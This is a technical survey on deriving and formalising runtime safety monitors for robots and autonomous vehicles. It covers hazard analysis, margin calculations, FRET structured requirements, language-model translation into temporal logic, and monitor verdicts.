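The two factory robots did similar work, but one analyst interpreted nearly half of the deviations and the other about one in seventeen. Differences between the diagrams probably explain some of this, but the guide words also leave a lot to judgement. The numbers of hazards are much closer, which is reassuring. Many deviations lead to the same hazard, so an analyst who skips one deviation may still find the hazard through another.

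According to LAAS-CNRS, the software tool for HAZOP-UML no longer has support, but companies including Sterela have taken up the method.

### STPA

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands to the things they control and receive feedback from them. For each command, the analyst then looks for situations in which it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. The result is a list of *unsafe control actions*.

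A hazard analysis of a hypothetical driverless shuttle might include the line "The driving software does not command braking when a pedestrian is on the crossing and the shuttle is about to come within its stopping distance." Reversing this line gives the constraint that the software must command braking in that situation. The words after "when" are a draft of the monitor's trigger condition. If that condition is met and the software hasn't commanded braking, the monitor can apply the brakes itself.

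The same form works for an automatic system. The statement "The door controller commands the doors to open while the train is moving" leads to an interlock that blocks the command unless the measured speed is zero. The train's designers can go through all the door controller's commands in an afternoon. The shuttle's software also has few commands (steer, brake, accelerate), but there are far more situations that make them unsafe, and the analyst has to think of those situations.

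After listing the unsafe control actions, the analyst works out *loss scenarios*, which explain how each action could occur. Gautham and colleagues used these scenarios in 2022 to specify several monitors for one system. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) summarises their framework as identifying causal factors for the loss scenarios, formalising the context and assumptions, and deriving separate monitors for data, the network and functions.

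On the shuttle, for example, the software might fail to brake because the radar keeps repeating an old reading, because a message arrives late, or because the braking function makes an error with correct inputs. A data monitor could check that the readings change, a network monitor could check the age of each message, and a functional monitor could compare the inputs with the brake command. These monitors can detect these problems while the pedestrian is still far away. But they cover only the causes on the list, so the shuttle also needs the distance condition, which applies whatever the cause.

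Guiochet objects that STPA doesn't model scenarios of use and that its representation of users as controllers is unclear for robots that interact with people. He is comparing STPA with his own method, but his objection has some merit for the walking aid. A patient who leans on its handles is giving it a command and relying on it for support at the same time, and a diagram of commands and feedback shows only the command well.

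### The hazards of the runway robot

In Masson's analysis of the Sterela robot, few deviations led to conditions for a monitor to check. The analysis started from 5 use cases containing 24 conditions, and 5 sequence diagrams containing 47 messages. Of the 1,623 deviations it generated, 226 had a concrete interpretation, and 97 of those had a severity above zero. These 97 corresponded to ten hazards, and the monitor could address four of them.

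| Message | Guide word | Deviation and effect | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the map | Other than | The operator loads the wrong map, and the robot may drive through a prohibited zone | Mark the zones so that the robot can detect them even with a wrong map, and monitor the distance to them |
| Move to runway 1 | Other than | The robot goes to another runway, which may be open to planes | The control tower validates the mission, and the operator checks the runway |
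| Follow the line | No | The robot leaves the line of lamps and may hit one | Fit a collision-avoidance mechanism |

The second line in the table produces no rule for the monitor. Masson leaves the hazard of a runway open to planes, along with four other hazards, to an operating rule, and uses the robot's mechanical structure to deal with falling debris. The remaining hazards are dangerous speed, entering a prohibited zone, colliding with an obstacle, and being unable to clear the runway.

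Three of these translate easily. Dangerous speed becomes an upper limit on speed, a prohibited zone becomes a minimum distance from its boundary, and collision becomes an invariant about obstacles, which for Masson include the lamps. The table's first line adds information that the invariant alone doesn't contain. If the monitor calculated its distance from the zone only from the map the operator loaded, an error in the map would affect both the planner and the monitor. The markings on the ground allow the monitor to detect such an error.

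The hazard of being unable to free the runway was harder to turn into a condition the monitor could check. An early idea was that the robot would drive itself away if a plane had to make an emergency landing. That would have meant certifying everything the drive depends on, from navigation to the motors, and the robot might still stop halfway because it can't measure its battery charge precisely. Masson proposes that the operator fetch the robot instead, which requires knowing where it is. The robot regularly transmits its position, which she assumes to be correct, so the operator can lose track of it only if it moves while the link is down. The invariant therefore became "the robot must not move if the communication is not operational". The monitor can check this from the robot's speed and the time since the link failed, and the safety rule later synthesised from the invariant brings the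 robot to a full stop.

That condition could not have been derived from the hazard alone. Masson wrote in 2019 that no method existed for this step and that people had to do it by hand, relying on their expertise. The guide words make the search for hazards systematic, and software can help with the rules once the invariants exist, but a person still has to turn the hazard "the runway cannot be freed" into the condition "do not move without a link".

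### When a margin exists

Mekki-Mokhtar and colleagues provide a series of questions for deciding whether a monitor can enforce a given *safety condition*, their term for a condition that is sufficient to avoid a dangerous situation.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the monitor observe the variables? | Look for a margin | Add a sensor; if that is impossible, use another safety mechanism or revise the design |
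| Do the values of the variables leave room for a margin? | Put the trigger at the edge of the margin | Consider a margin in time |
| Can the condition fail briefly without harm? | Trigger after a set time | Leave the condition to another device, such as an interlock |
| Can the monitor carry out a suitable intervention? | The safety rule is complete | Use another mechanism or revise the design |

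A monitor can trigger before a robot reaches a speed limit of 1.0 m/s, because the robot has to pass through 0.9 m/s first. The walking aid's condition that the patient holds both handles has no such intermediate values, since a hand either holds a handle or doesn't. But a patient can let go for a moment without falling, so the monitor could trigger when a handle has been free for more than half a second (an invented figure).

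Some conditions allow neither kind of margin. Suppose the robot must never start to lower a patient unless there is a seat behind them. There is no value between starting and not starting, and even a brief violation is dangerous, so an interlock has to block the command in advance. Mekki-Mokhtar and colleagues reserve the term "safety invariant" for such conditions, a narrower sense than Masson's.

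In 2011 they were still working out when a margin exists. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems*, their 2012 paper, states the conditions and proposes an alternative for cases where no margin is possible. The method is to identify the critical transitions, the steps by which the system can enter a catastrophic state, and try to define a margin on each. The example is again the walking aid.

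Looking at transitions helps most when an invariant contains several variables. Masson discusses a factory robot whose arm must not be extended while its base moves faster than a set speed. The robot can violate this invariant in two ways. If the arm is already extended and the base accelerates, the monitor can brake at a speed slightly below the limit. If the base is already moving fast and the arm starts to extend, a monitor that can observe only "folded" or "extended" has no margin and must block the command to extend the arm. The invariant therefore needs two trigger conditions, and someone who considered only speed would miss the second.

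The size of a margin depends partly on how much work the robot should get done, because more safety often means less availability. Mekki-Mokhtar and colleagues therefore want the robot's designers and the safety experts to set the margin together.

### The margin for a robot approaching a person

Suppose a robot drives at 1.0 m/s towards a person who is standing still. The invariant is that the moving robot never touches a person, and the monitor observes the distance between them. The brakes take hold 0.2 seconds after the person comes within the trigger distance, a delay that includes the wait for the next sensor reading. They then slow the robot at 1.0 m/s². The sensor may overestimate the distance by up to 0.1 m.

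The robot travels 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2 m before it starts to brake. It then needs 1.0² / (2 × 1.0) = 0.5 m to stop. With the sensor error, the trigger distance is

0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8 m.

The trigger condition is therefore "the robot is moving towards a person and the measured distance is 0.8 m or less".

If the person walks towards the robot, they cover some of the distance themselves. The robot needs 0.2 seconds to react and 1.0 second to brake, so the person has 1.2 seconds to walk. For a robot at speed v with reaction time t, braking a and sensor error e, and a person walking at speed w, the trigger distance is

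d = vt + v²/(2a) + e + w(t + v/a).

At the walking speed of 1.6 m/s from ISO 13855, the last term is 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92 m, which increases the trigger distance from 0.8 m to 2.72 m. Even at that distance, the rule ensures only that the robot has stopped by the time the person reaches it, so the person can still walk into the stopped robot.

The monitor can't predict whether someone standing still will stay there. If the robot uses the 0.8 m rule and the person sets off towards it at 1.6 m/s just as the rule triggers, they collide about 0.3 seconds later. The robot is then still moving at nearly 0.9 m/s, so the brakes have hardly helped. An author who can't rule this out has to use the larger distance.

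In a hospital corridor, a robot that stops whenever someone is within 2.72 m will stand still for much of the day. Slowing to 0.3 m/s near people would reduce the trigger distance to about 1.0 m, so a limit that depends on speed can be much more permissive than a fixed one.

The figure that applies can also depend on where the robot works. The rules in *Systematic Specification of a Service Safety Monitor for Autonomous Vehicles* depend on the vehicle's mode and situation because the hazard and risk analysis behind them considers both. A similar analysis of the robot might justify 0.8 m in a storeroom closed to people, where everything in the robot's path stands still, and 2.72 m in the corridor.

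This makes the rules less restrictive but gives the author more to analyse. Four modes and six situations already make 24 combinations for each hazard. The monitor must also recognise the situation correctly, because 0.8 m is the wrong distance if someone leaves the storeroom door open and a visitor walks in.

### Hazards nobody listed

All these methods start from a description of the system, and an analyst can easily overlook what the description leaves out. For example, the sequence diagram for the Sterela robot's mission has two participants, the operator and the robot. It doesn't show a mechanic who has stayed behind on the runway or an animal crossing it.

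An invariant may cover more than the analysis did if it is stated in terms of the harm rather than the particular cause that came up in the analysis. "The robot must not collide with an obstacle" applies to the mechanic and the animal as well as to the lamps, provided the sensors detect them. This doesn't help with a kind of harm that nobody considered. A rule about collisions would not have stopped the security robot in Washington from driving down the stairs.

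*Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) argues that methods developed for automatic systems are weak because they don't help analysts find interactions with features of the surroundings that have nothing to do with the robot's mission. It proposes a variant of preliminary hazard analysis for mobile robots that addresses this weakness. The University of York's guidance has also moved in this direction. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) includes a stage that identifies hazardous scenarios by starting from the interactions between the system and its environment.

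Guiochet acknowledges that HAZOP-UML has a related gap. Its diagrams and tables don't explicitly include conditions such as light level, although the same scenario may have different consequences in the dark. The Sterela robot works at night, so the analyst has to remember to consider darkness without a guide word as a prompt.

Conditions can also be found in recordings of the system at work. Masson describes a study in which a program inferred from a drone's execution traces that the drone could land only if the platform was horizontal. No analyst had to identify that hazard beforehand. But the program needs extensive test runs, which Masson considers a serious restriction, and it finds only conditions that always held in them. If every test took place in daylight, "the drone lands only in daylight" would fit the traces just as well.

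Unlisted hazards are a much smaller problem for automatic systems than for autonomous ones. The surroundings of a press or a reactor usually change deliberately, as when somebody moves a fence or connects a new pipe, and the plant's owner can require a new analysis before each change. A delivery robot's surroundings change without anyone consulting its designers, who can add a new hazard to the list only after someone has noticed it. Until then, the robot's safety depends on how general its invariants are.

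### Variables nobody can observe

A hazard analysis may identify the right quantity to monitor, but the monitor may be unable to measure it. Schubert and colleagues give the example of a self-driving vehicle approaching a crosswalk. The hazard is that the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian, so a safety engineer may want to monitor the probability of a missed detection. The vehicle can't measure this while driving, because that would require information about the pedestrian it has missed.

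They suggest that the engineers responsible for the function propose substitutes. Several versions of the perception model can process the same picture, and disagreement between them indicates uncertainty. The time of day, the weather and the speed of the vehicle are also measurable and affect how well the vehicle perceives its surroundings. Some may already appear as limits in the vehicle's operational design domain.

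A substitute is useful only if it changes when the hidden quantity does. Several models trained on similar pictures may all miss a person in an unusual costume, and so agree even though they are wrong. The lift door's sensor, by contrast, erred on the safe side. The specification's author should therefore find out which way each substitute errs. If a substitute can indicate safe conditions when there is danger, the monitor needs further protection, such as a lower speed at every crosswalk.

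If no substitute is good enough, the table of questions leads to another safety mechanism or a design change. Masson made such a design change by choosing to have the operator fetch the runway robot, which removed the need to know the battery charge.

Designers of automatic systems also face quantities their sensors can't measure, such as the temperature of a hot spot between two sensors in a reactor. They can usually add a sensor, because the reactor doesn't move and they know where to look. For an autonomous vehicle, often no sensor can measure what matters most, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. Whoever specifies the monitor then has to assume the worst case and set a larger margin.

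### Margins that rest on assumed worst cases

The 0.8 m margin is adequate only if the figures used to calculate it are correct. If the floor is wet and the robot brakes at 0.5 m/s², it needs 1.0 m to stop, and the trigger distance should be 1.3 m. With the trigger still at 0.8 m and the sensor error at its worst, the robot hits the person at about 0.7 m/s, even though the monitor works exactly as specified.

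A similar thing happened to the light curtain when the press's brakes wore out. But the press has one stopping time, which a technician can measure at every inspection. The robot's braking depends on the floor, the slope, its load and its tyres, and some of these change within a single journey. People's speeds vary too, and someone running at 3 m/s would raise the trigger distance from 2.72 m to 4.4 m. If the author assumes the worst value for every factor, the robot will be very safe but will rarely move, so the author has to decide which cases to leave out to get a practical figure.

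The author can at least write these decisions down and let the system check them. A developer often has to present a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough under stated assumptions. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) derive monitoring requirements by analyzing such arguments. Schubert and colleagues describe a related recommendation to attach measurable indicators to the argument's claims so that developers can see whether the underlying assumptions hold.

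The safety case for the approaching robot might include the claim that it stops in time for anyone standing still. This claim depends on braking of at least 1.0 m/s², a reaction time of at most 0.2 seconds and a sensor error of at most 0.1 m. The robot brakes many times a day in ordinary work, so the monitor could measure its deceleration whenever it brakes fully. If the deceleration falls below 1.0 m/s², the monitor could impose a lower speed until a technician has examined the brakes. This condition comes from the argument about the margin rather than from the list of hazards.

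Such checks work better for gradual changes than for sudden ones. Checking repeated stops on a dry floor reveals a worn brake early, but it doesn't show that the robot will stop on a patch of water around the next corner. To account for the water, the monitor needs a sensor that detects it or a margin that already allows for it.

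## Writing requirements in structured language and translating them into logic

A safety engineer often first writes a rule as an ordinary sentence, such as "stop if a person is near". Whoever programs the monitor then has to settle what the sentence leaves open. "Near" needs a distance, and the safety margin calculation gave 0.8 m for someone standing still. The rule may apply all the time or only while the robot drives between rooms. The robot may have to stop at once or within a second, and then stay stopped while the person is near or only halt briefly. Even "if" can mean either the moment the person comes near or the whole time they are near.

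Two programmers could interpret these points differently and both claim to have followed the sentence. Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) encountered this problem in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, when they collected 116 requirements from publications on space missions. The original wording often omitted the timing, so they mostly had to infer it from what they knew of the mission.

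A structured language, a restricted form of English with a fixed order of fields, requires the engineer to settle these points while writing. Software then translates each sentence into temporal logic, a formal language for stating conditions on the order and timing of events.

### The fields of a FRET requirement

NASA's open-source Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) uses a restricted form of English called FRETISH. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes the fields of FRETISH, and the table lists the main five.

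| Field | What the author states | If the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The operating mode in which the requirement applies, for example in, before or after "docking" | It applies in every mode |
| Condition | What activates the requirement: "upon" for the moment something becomes true, "whenever" for every moment at which it is true | It applies from the start of the scope |
| Component | The part of the system that must comply | Not allowed |
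| Timing | One of ten options, such as "immediately", "within 10 seconds", "always" or "until" | "Eventually" |
| Response | "Satisfy", followed by an expression that is either true or false | Not allowed |

Two of these conventions can easily mislead someone specifying a monitor. FRET treats "if" and "when" as synonyms of "upon", so "if a person is near" refers only to the moment the person comes near. Also, a requirement with no timing has no deadline, so "Upon person_near the Robot shall satisfy stopped" is satisfied even if the robot stops a week later. This makes it a liveness property that no monitor can find violated.

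### The requirement for a robot that must slow down

Suppose a robot must slow down within 1 second of a person coming closer than 0.8 m, and "slow" means at most 0.3 m/s. In FRETISH this becomes:

`upon person_distance < 0.8 the Robot shall within 1 second satisfy speed <= 0.3`

Let *near* stand for the condition and *slow* for the response, and let the system take ten readings per second, so that 1 second is ten steps. Under the translation rules that Mavridou and colleagues give, the formula is

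G((¬near ∧ X near) → X F≤10 slow) ∧ (near → F≤10 slow).

G means "at every step", X means "at the next step", and F≤10 means "now or within the next ten steps". The first half requires the robot to be slow within ten steps of any change from not near to near. The second half covers the case where a person is already near when the robot starts, which is easy to forget when writing the formula by hand.

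With "whenever" in place of "upon", the formula is shorter:

G(near → F≤10 slow).

Imagine that a person steps in front of the robot and stays there for five seconds. The robot slows to 0.3 m/s after 0.9 seconds but speeds up again after two. It satisfies the "upon" version, because it was slow once during the first second. It violates the "whenever" version, which requires a slow moment in the second after every step at which the person is near. But a robot that slowed for an instant in every second and otherwise drove fast would satisfy even that version. The engineer almost certainly meant the robot to stay slow, which takes a second requirement:

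`whenever near & slow the Robot shall at the next timepoint satisfy slow | !near`

Here `&` means "and", `|` means "or" and `!` means "not". Once the robot is slow near a person, it must stay slow until the person is no longer near.

Adding a scope to a requirement can weaken it. For example, a robot may be required to slow down within one second of a person appearing. If the requirement begins "in delivery mode", the deadline applies only if the robot stays in that mode for the full second, so a robot that switches to docking mode after half a second no longer has to slow down. On a machine with a fixed cycle, a reviewer can check each change of mode for such gaps. An autonomous robot's planner may change mode at any time, so it is safer to leave the scope of a safety requirement empty.

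FRET offers some help with these subtleties. Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues explain in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* that the tool shows each requirement's exact meaning in words and as a diagram, and lets users simulate the formula. A user who entered the five-second example would see that the "upon" version accepts it.

### From a requirement to monitor code

The formula above refers to the future, but a running monitor can observe only what has already happened, so FRET also produces a past-time version. For the slowing robot, this version requires that, at every step so far, if a person came near exactly one second earlier and the robot was not slow then, the robot has been slow at some step since.

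*Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) describes how to turn such a formula into a program. The engineer first specifies in FRET the type of each variable and whether it is an input, an output or an expression built from other variables. A second tool, Ogma, converts the formulas and this information into a specification for Copilot, a language for monitors, and Copilot generates C code. The code contains no loops and needs a predictable amount of time and memory, so it suits small embedded computers. The surrounding application reads the sensors, passes their values to the monitor and calls it at each step.

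When the monitor detects a violation, it calls a handler function, which the engineer must write separately in C. The structured requirement therefore specifies what the monitor checks but not the intervention.

It also omits the release condition. To test the approach, the researchers stalled an aircraft in a flight simulator and required it to regain a safe airspeed within 10 seconds. The monitor raised its signal after the 10 seconds and kept it on after the aircraft had recovered. The formula covers the whole flight so far, so a single violation makes it permanently false. The handler therefore needs a separate release condition.

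The moment of detection matters even more. The monitor for the slowing robot can report a violation only when the second is over. A robot that ignores the person and continues at 1.0 m/s covers the 0.8 m before then and hits them. Such a monitor is useful for testing whether the controller obeys the requirement, but it can't serve as the last barrier. For that, the author has to word the requirement so that the robot violates it on entering a warning state:

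`the Robot shall always satisfy person_distance >= 0.8 | speed <= 0.3`

The monitor now calls the handler as soon as a fast robot is too close to someone, while there is still room to brake.

NASA has used the same tools for autonomous machines. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes their use with ICAROUS, NASA's software for unmanned aircraft. In *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), Perez, Mavridou and colleagues extended Ogma to generate monitors as ready-made packages for ROS2, a widely used software framework for robots.

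### Patterns for robotic missions

Many requirements share the same few structures, so engineers can reuse tested templates. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) catalogues such templates. Each entry gives the pattern's purpose, known uses, relations to other patterns and a formula in temporal logic. A tool called PsALM lets developers use the patterns to specify missions in structured English. The researchers collected 1,251 formal specifications from robot development environments and publications, and could obtain 1,154 of them (92%) from the patterns.

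The catalogue covers missions in general, including which places to visit and in what order. Someone writing monitor rules mostly needs its avoidance and reaction patterns. The "instant", "prompt" and "delayed" reaction patterns differ only in whether the response must come at the same moment, at the next step or at some later time. A delayed reaction has no deadline, so it is unsuitable for a monitor.

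Etumi and colleagues tried the patterns on their 116 space requirements. Only 41 fitted an existing pattern as it stood, while 52 needed a variation, often because the requirement applied in a single operating mode. They also added five patterns. One of these is the keep-out zone, which requires that whenever the robot is moving, it is outside a given area:

G(moving → ¬zone).

The five experts interviewed thought this pattern was especially important for safety. Some suggested adding a safety margin around the forbidden zone, in which the robot slows down. Several pointed out that a robot may be able to enter a forbidden zone briefly without harm, but the pattern cannot specify how long it may stay there. Almost all wanted patterns for handling faults and recovering from failures.

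### Requirements with probabilities

"The detector shall always detect a person" is a requirement that no camera system can meet. Engineers may instead require detection with a stated probability, and in 2025 Mavridou and colleagues added a field for this to FRETISH. One requirement in their study concerns a system that watches for a *runway incursion*, meaning something on the runway that should not be there:

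`whenever incursion the Detector shall with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks satisfy detected`

FRET translates such a sentence into PCTL*, a temporal logic with probabilities. The core of the result is

G(incursion → P>0.9999[F≤10 detected]).

Mavridou and colleagues put the probability just before the timing, so that it applies only to what happens after an incursion. This avoids a problem that would arise if the probability came first and applied to the whole sentence. Suppose an incursion happens on one flight in a thousand. A detector that never worked would then still satisfy the requirement with probability 0.999, because most flights have no incursion.

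Their extensions raised the number of possible combinations of fields from 160 to 560, too many to check reliably by inspection. To test the translation, they generated more than 7,000 small random models in which a system moves between states with known probabilities. For each model, one program worked out from the fields whether the requirement held, and the model checker PRISM evaluated the generated formula. Any disagreement pointed to an error. One error affected requirements that apply "in" a mode. The faulty formula imposed no constraint if the system never left the mode, although the requirement should still apply. Mavridou and colleagues write that the faulty and correct formulas look so alike that a reader could easily miss the difference. They also proved that every generated formula is grammatically correct, but they rely on these tests, which aren't exhaustive, to check its meaning.

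The extended language could express 334 of 391 requirements (85%) from publications, a public benchmark and an aircraft project at the RTX Technology Research Center. Most of the requirements it couldn't express involved forms of timing that FRET doesn't support, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units". It could express all 21 requirements from the aircraft project, but confirming that the formulas had the intended meaning took about 30 hours of discussion with the industrial partner, who already had expertise in formal logic.

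A monitor can make only limited use of such a requirement. One missed incursion doesn't prove that the probability is below 0.9999, and a monitor that relies on the same detector won't detect the miss. The aircraft project analysed its formulas on a probabilistic model of the system.

### Translation by language models

A language model can write the formula directly from an ordinary sentence. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from PURE, a data set of software requirements documents. Each model translated each requirement five times in separate sessions, and the researchers judged by hand whether each of the 450 formulas had the right meaning. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

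The most common fault was leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases). In 29 cases the model defined one of the formula's basic statements badly, and 18 formulas lacked a necessary temporal operator. Another 23 could be true even when the system violated the requirement. These are the most dangerous for a monitor, because it can miss the violation.

One requirement allowed a manual override except under two named conditions. A typical wrong formula stated that if neither condition holds, the system permits the override. This formula doesn't forbid the override when one of the conditions holds, so a system that always permits it satisfies the formula. The equivalent mistake for a robot would be to translate "the robot may drive fast except when a person is near" as "if nobody is near, the robot drives fast". A monitor built from that formula would flag a robot for driving slowly in an empty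 corridor, but would not flag one for driving fast beside a child.

Only about one attempt in six got this requirement right, and four of the six models failed all five times. Voting among several models would not have helped, because they tended to make the same mistake. Agreement between one model's attempts is also a poor guide to correctness. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but also the least consistent, partly because it wrote correct formulas in several different forms.

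The percentages are rough because they are based on only 15 requirements, and Newcomb and Ochoa expect their findings about typical errors to outlast the ranking of models. They suggest that engineers define the basic statements in advance and inspect every "if–then" by hand. They also had the models explain how each formula matched the sentence, and they recommend a tool that draws formulas as timelines. The timeline seems the safer check, because a model that has misread a requirement may well repeat the mistake in its explanation.

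Another approach has the model do less of the translation. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), the model only breaks the sentence down into a structured tree, and fixed rules translate the tree into logic. FRETISH can serve as the intermediate form instead. Mavridou and colleagues report that in one of their projects, translating into FRETISH first was significantly more accurate than translating straight into logic. They give no figures for that project, and the 18–43% improvement they cite comes from a study of translating program code. An engineer can also review the FRETISH sentence before anyone relies on the formula.

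In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) proposes a larger role for language models in monitoring autonomous systems. A model would draft specifications from ordinary requirements and predict how the current trace might continue, so that a formal monitor could warn earlier. If the predictions proved unreliable, the monitor would discard them and check only what had happened. The paper reports no experiments, and Ferrando acknowledges that engineers could not accept a generated specification without formal validation and that a language model may respond too slowly for a car or a medical robot.

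### Readable sentences with unintended meanings

The main argument for structured language is that people who can't read temporal logic can still review the specification. An assessor can read the FRETISH sentence about the slowing robot and ask why it allows a whole second. Writing requirements in this form also helps to reveal missing ones. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes an aircraft engine controller for which an industrial partner supplied 14 requirements. Discussions with the partner and a study of the test cases increased the number to 42. Structured language can also expose slips. One ordinary sentence in the aircraft project gives the required detection probability as "greater than 0.99%", which would permit a detector that misses 99 incursions in 100, while the FRETISH version has 0.9999.

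A sentence can be easy to read and still be wrong. Etumi and colleagues formalise the rule that small satellites must stay inside a two-metre cube as `x<2 & y<2 & z<2`. A satellite at x = −5 can satisfy this formula although it is far outside the cube. They also describe their keep-out pattern as stricter than an older one, G(moving → G ¬zone). In standard temporal logic, where G includes the present step, the older pattern is stricter, because once the robot has moved, it may never be in the zone again, even when parked. If specialists can misjudge a short formula, an assessor who has only read the sentence shouldn't be confident of its meaning. The industrial partner in the aircraft project likewise found that novices need more than intuition to understand conditions and modes. Reviewers need to test requirements against traces, including some that the requirements ought to reject.

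Farrell and colleagues describe four projects that suggest how well the language suits different machines. Designers set the behaviour of the engine controller and the lung ventilator in advance, whereas the inspection rover chooses its own goals and the robot arm works out how to grasp a spent rocket stage.

| System | Requirements in FRETISH | With a scope | With a condition | "Eventually" or no timing |
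|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine controller | 42 | 4 | 42 | 14 |
| Lung ventilator | 121 | 72 | 70 | 22 |
| Inspection rover | 28 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Grasping arm | 20 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

The projects had different aims and used different versions of FRET, so their numbers can be compared only cautiously. Still, the requirements for the first two systems make good use of the fields by stating what the machine must do in a given mode or after a given event, so an engineer can go through the modes and events one by one.

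Most requirements for the two robots are general rules such as "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0". That rule is clear, but its author still has to add a margin before a monitor can use it. Many of the other requirements have no deadline. Farrell and colleagues built monitors for the grasping arm by hand from its requirements, and running the monitors revealed errors in the requirements.

For an automatic system, the structured sentence can be close to a finished rule because the machine's modes and sensor signals already exist as variables. For an autonomous system, the sentence still specifies the timing and logic, but it leaves the hardest terms undefined. For example, FRET accepts `person_distance` as a variable even if the robot's sensors can't detect a person lying on the floor.

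## Expressing conditions in temporal logic and stream languages

FRET translates a sentence such as the one about the slowing robot into temporal logic. Anyone who reviews the resulting formula, or needs a condition that FRET can't express, has to know what the symbols mean and what a monitor can conclude from the formula while the robot is still running.

### The operators of linear temporal logic

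In linear temporal logic (LTL), a trace is a sequence of steps, and each basic statement, such as "the guard is closed", is either true or false at every step. The connectives ¬, ∧, ∨ and → (not, and, or, implies) combine statements about a single step, while temporal operators refer to other steps.

| Operator | Name | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | Next | p is true at the next step |
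| F p | Eventually | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | Always | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q | Until | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that |
| H p | Historically | p is true now and was true at every earlier step |
| p S q | Since | q is true now or was true at some earlier step, and p has been true at every step after that |

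For a guarded press, the formula

G(descending → (guard_closed U at_top))

requires that whenever the press descends, the guard stays closed until the press is back at the top. Tools differ slightly in how they define "until". As Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out, some versions don't require q to happen at all, and some require p to remain true at the moment q begins. On the press, this decides whether the guard may open at the very step at which the press reaches the top.

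### Satisfied, violated or undecided

A running monitor has only the beginning of a trace, so it can reach one of three verdicts:

- *Satisfied*: every possible continuation satisfies the formula.
- *Violated*: no possible continuation satisfies it.
- *Undecided*: some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

A monitor for the lift rule G(moving → doors_closed) returns "violated" as soon as the lift moves with its doors open. It never returns "satisfied", because the lift could still break the rule later. Even if the lift works perfectly for thirty years, the verdict stays "undecided", so whoever connects the monitor to the brakes has to treat that verdict as normal. By contrast, a monitor for F docked returns "satisfied" permanently after the first docking. It never returns "violated", because until then a docking could still happen.

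For some formulas, no trace leads to a definite verdict. Suppose a robot must always return to its charger, however often it leaves. In LTL this is G F at_charger. Whatever the robot has done so far, it might keep returning for ever or never return again, so the verdict is always "undecided". *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), uses the usual definition: a formula is *monitorable* if every beginning of a trace can be continued to a definite verdict. The lift's rule is monitorable because a violation could follow any beginning that doesn't already contain one. Adding a deadline, such as one hour between visits, makes the charger's rule monitorable.

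Some monitors split the verdict "undecided" into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated". If a robot must receive an answer to each request it makes, the verdict is "presumably violated" while any request is unanswered and "presumably satisfied" otherwise. These verdicts are useful on an operator's screen, but "presumably violated" shouldn't trigger an intervention, because every request starts out unanswered.

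Engineers also check formulas against finished logs, where no verdict is "undecided" because nothing more can happen. Under the usual rules for finite traces, "eventually" must come true by the end of the log, and "always" holds if nothing in the log violates it. These rules can change a formula's meaning. For example, G F at_charger requires only that the robot is at its charger at the last step of the log.

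### Time limits and measured values

Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time intervals to the operators. F[0,10] p means that p becomes true within ten time units, which the previous formulas wrote as F≤10 p. Intervals can express the plant rule "close the steam valve, wait ten seconds, then open the vent", which needed a note beside the cause-and-effect matrix. With one step per second and two seconds allowed for opening the vent, the rule is

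G(steam_closes → (G[0,9] ¬vent_open ∧ F[10,12] vent_open)).

The statement steam_closes must be true only at the step when the valve closes. If it stayed true while the valve was shut, each later step would start a new ten-second wait, and no plant could comply.

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends MTL to measured quantities. A basic statement can be a comparison such as "distance ≥ 0.8", and time can be continuous, so an event may fall between two clock ticks.

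Because the signals are numbers, a monitor can also calculate by how much a trace satisfies or violates a formula. This number is the formula's *robustness*, written ρ. At time t:

- ρ(x ≥ c) = x(t) − c
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ) = the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
- ρ(G[a,b] φ) = the smallest value of ρ(φ) between t + a and t + b
- ρ(F[a,b] φ) = the largest value of ρ(φ) between t + a and t + b

A positive result means the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative one means it doesn't. "And" takes the smaller of its two values because both parts must hold. "Always" takes the smallest value over time because the condition must hold at every moment, while "eventually" takes the largest because the condition only has to hold once.

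Consider the rule "the distance to a person is always at least 0.8 m" and a robot that takes four readings.

| Reading | Reading minus 0.8 m | Smallest so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.7 | 0.7 | Undecided |
| 1.1 m | 0.3 | 0.3 | Undecided |
| 0.9 m | 0.1 | 0.1 | Undecided |
| 0.7 m | −0.1 | −0.1 | Violated |

The robustness over the four readings is −0.1 m. The first three readings established only that the final robustness could not exceed 0.1 m. Bartocci and colleagues describe a monitor that reports this kind of range, and its verdict becomes definite once the whole range lies on one side of zero.

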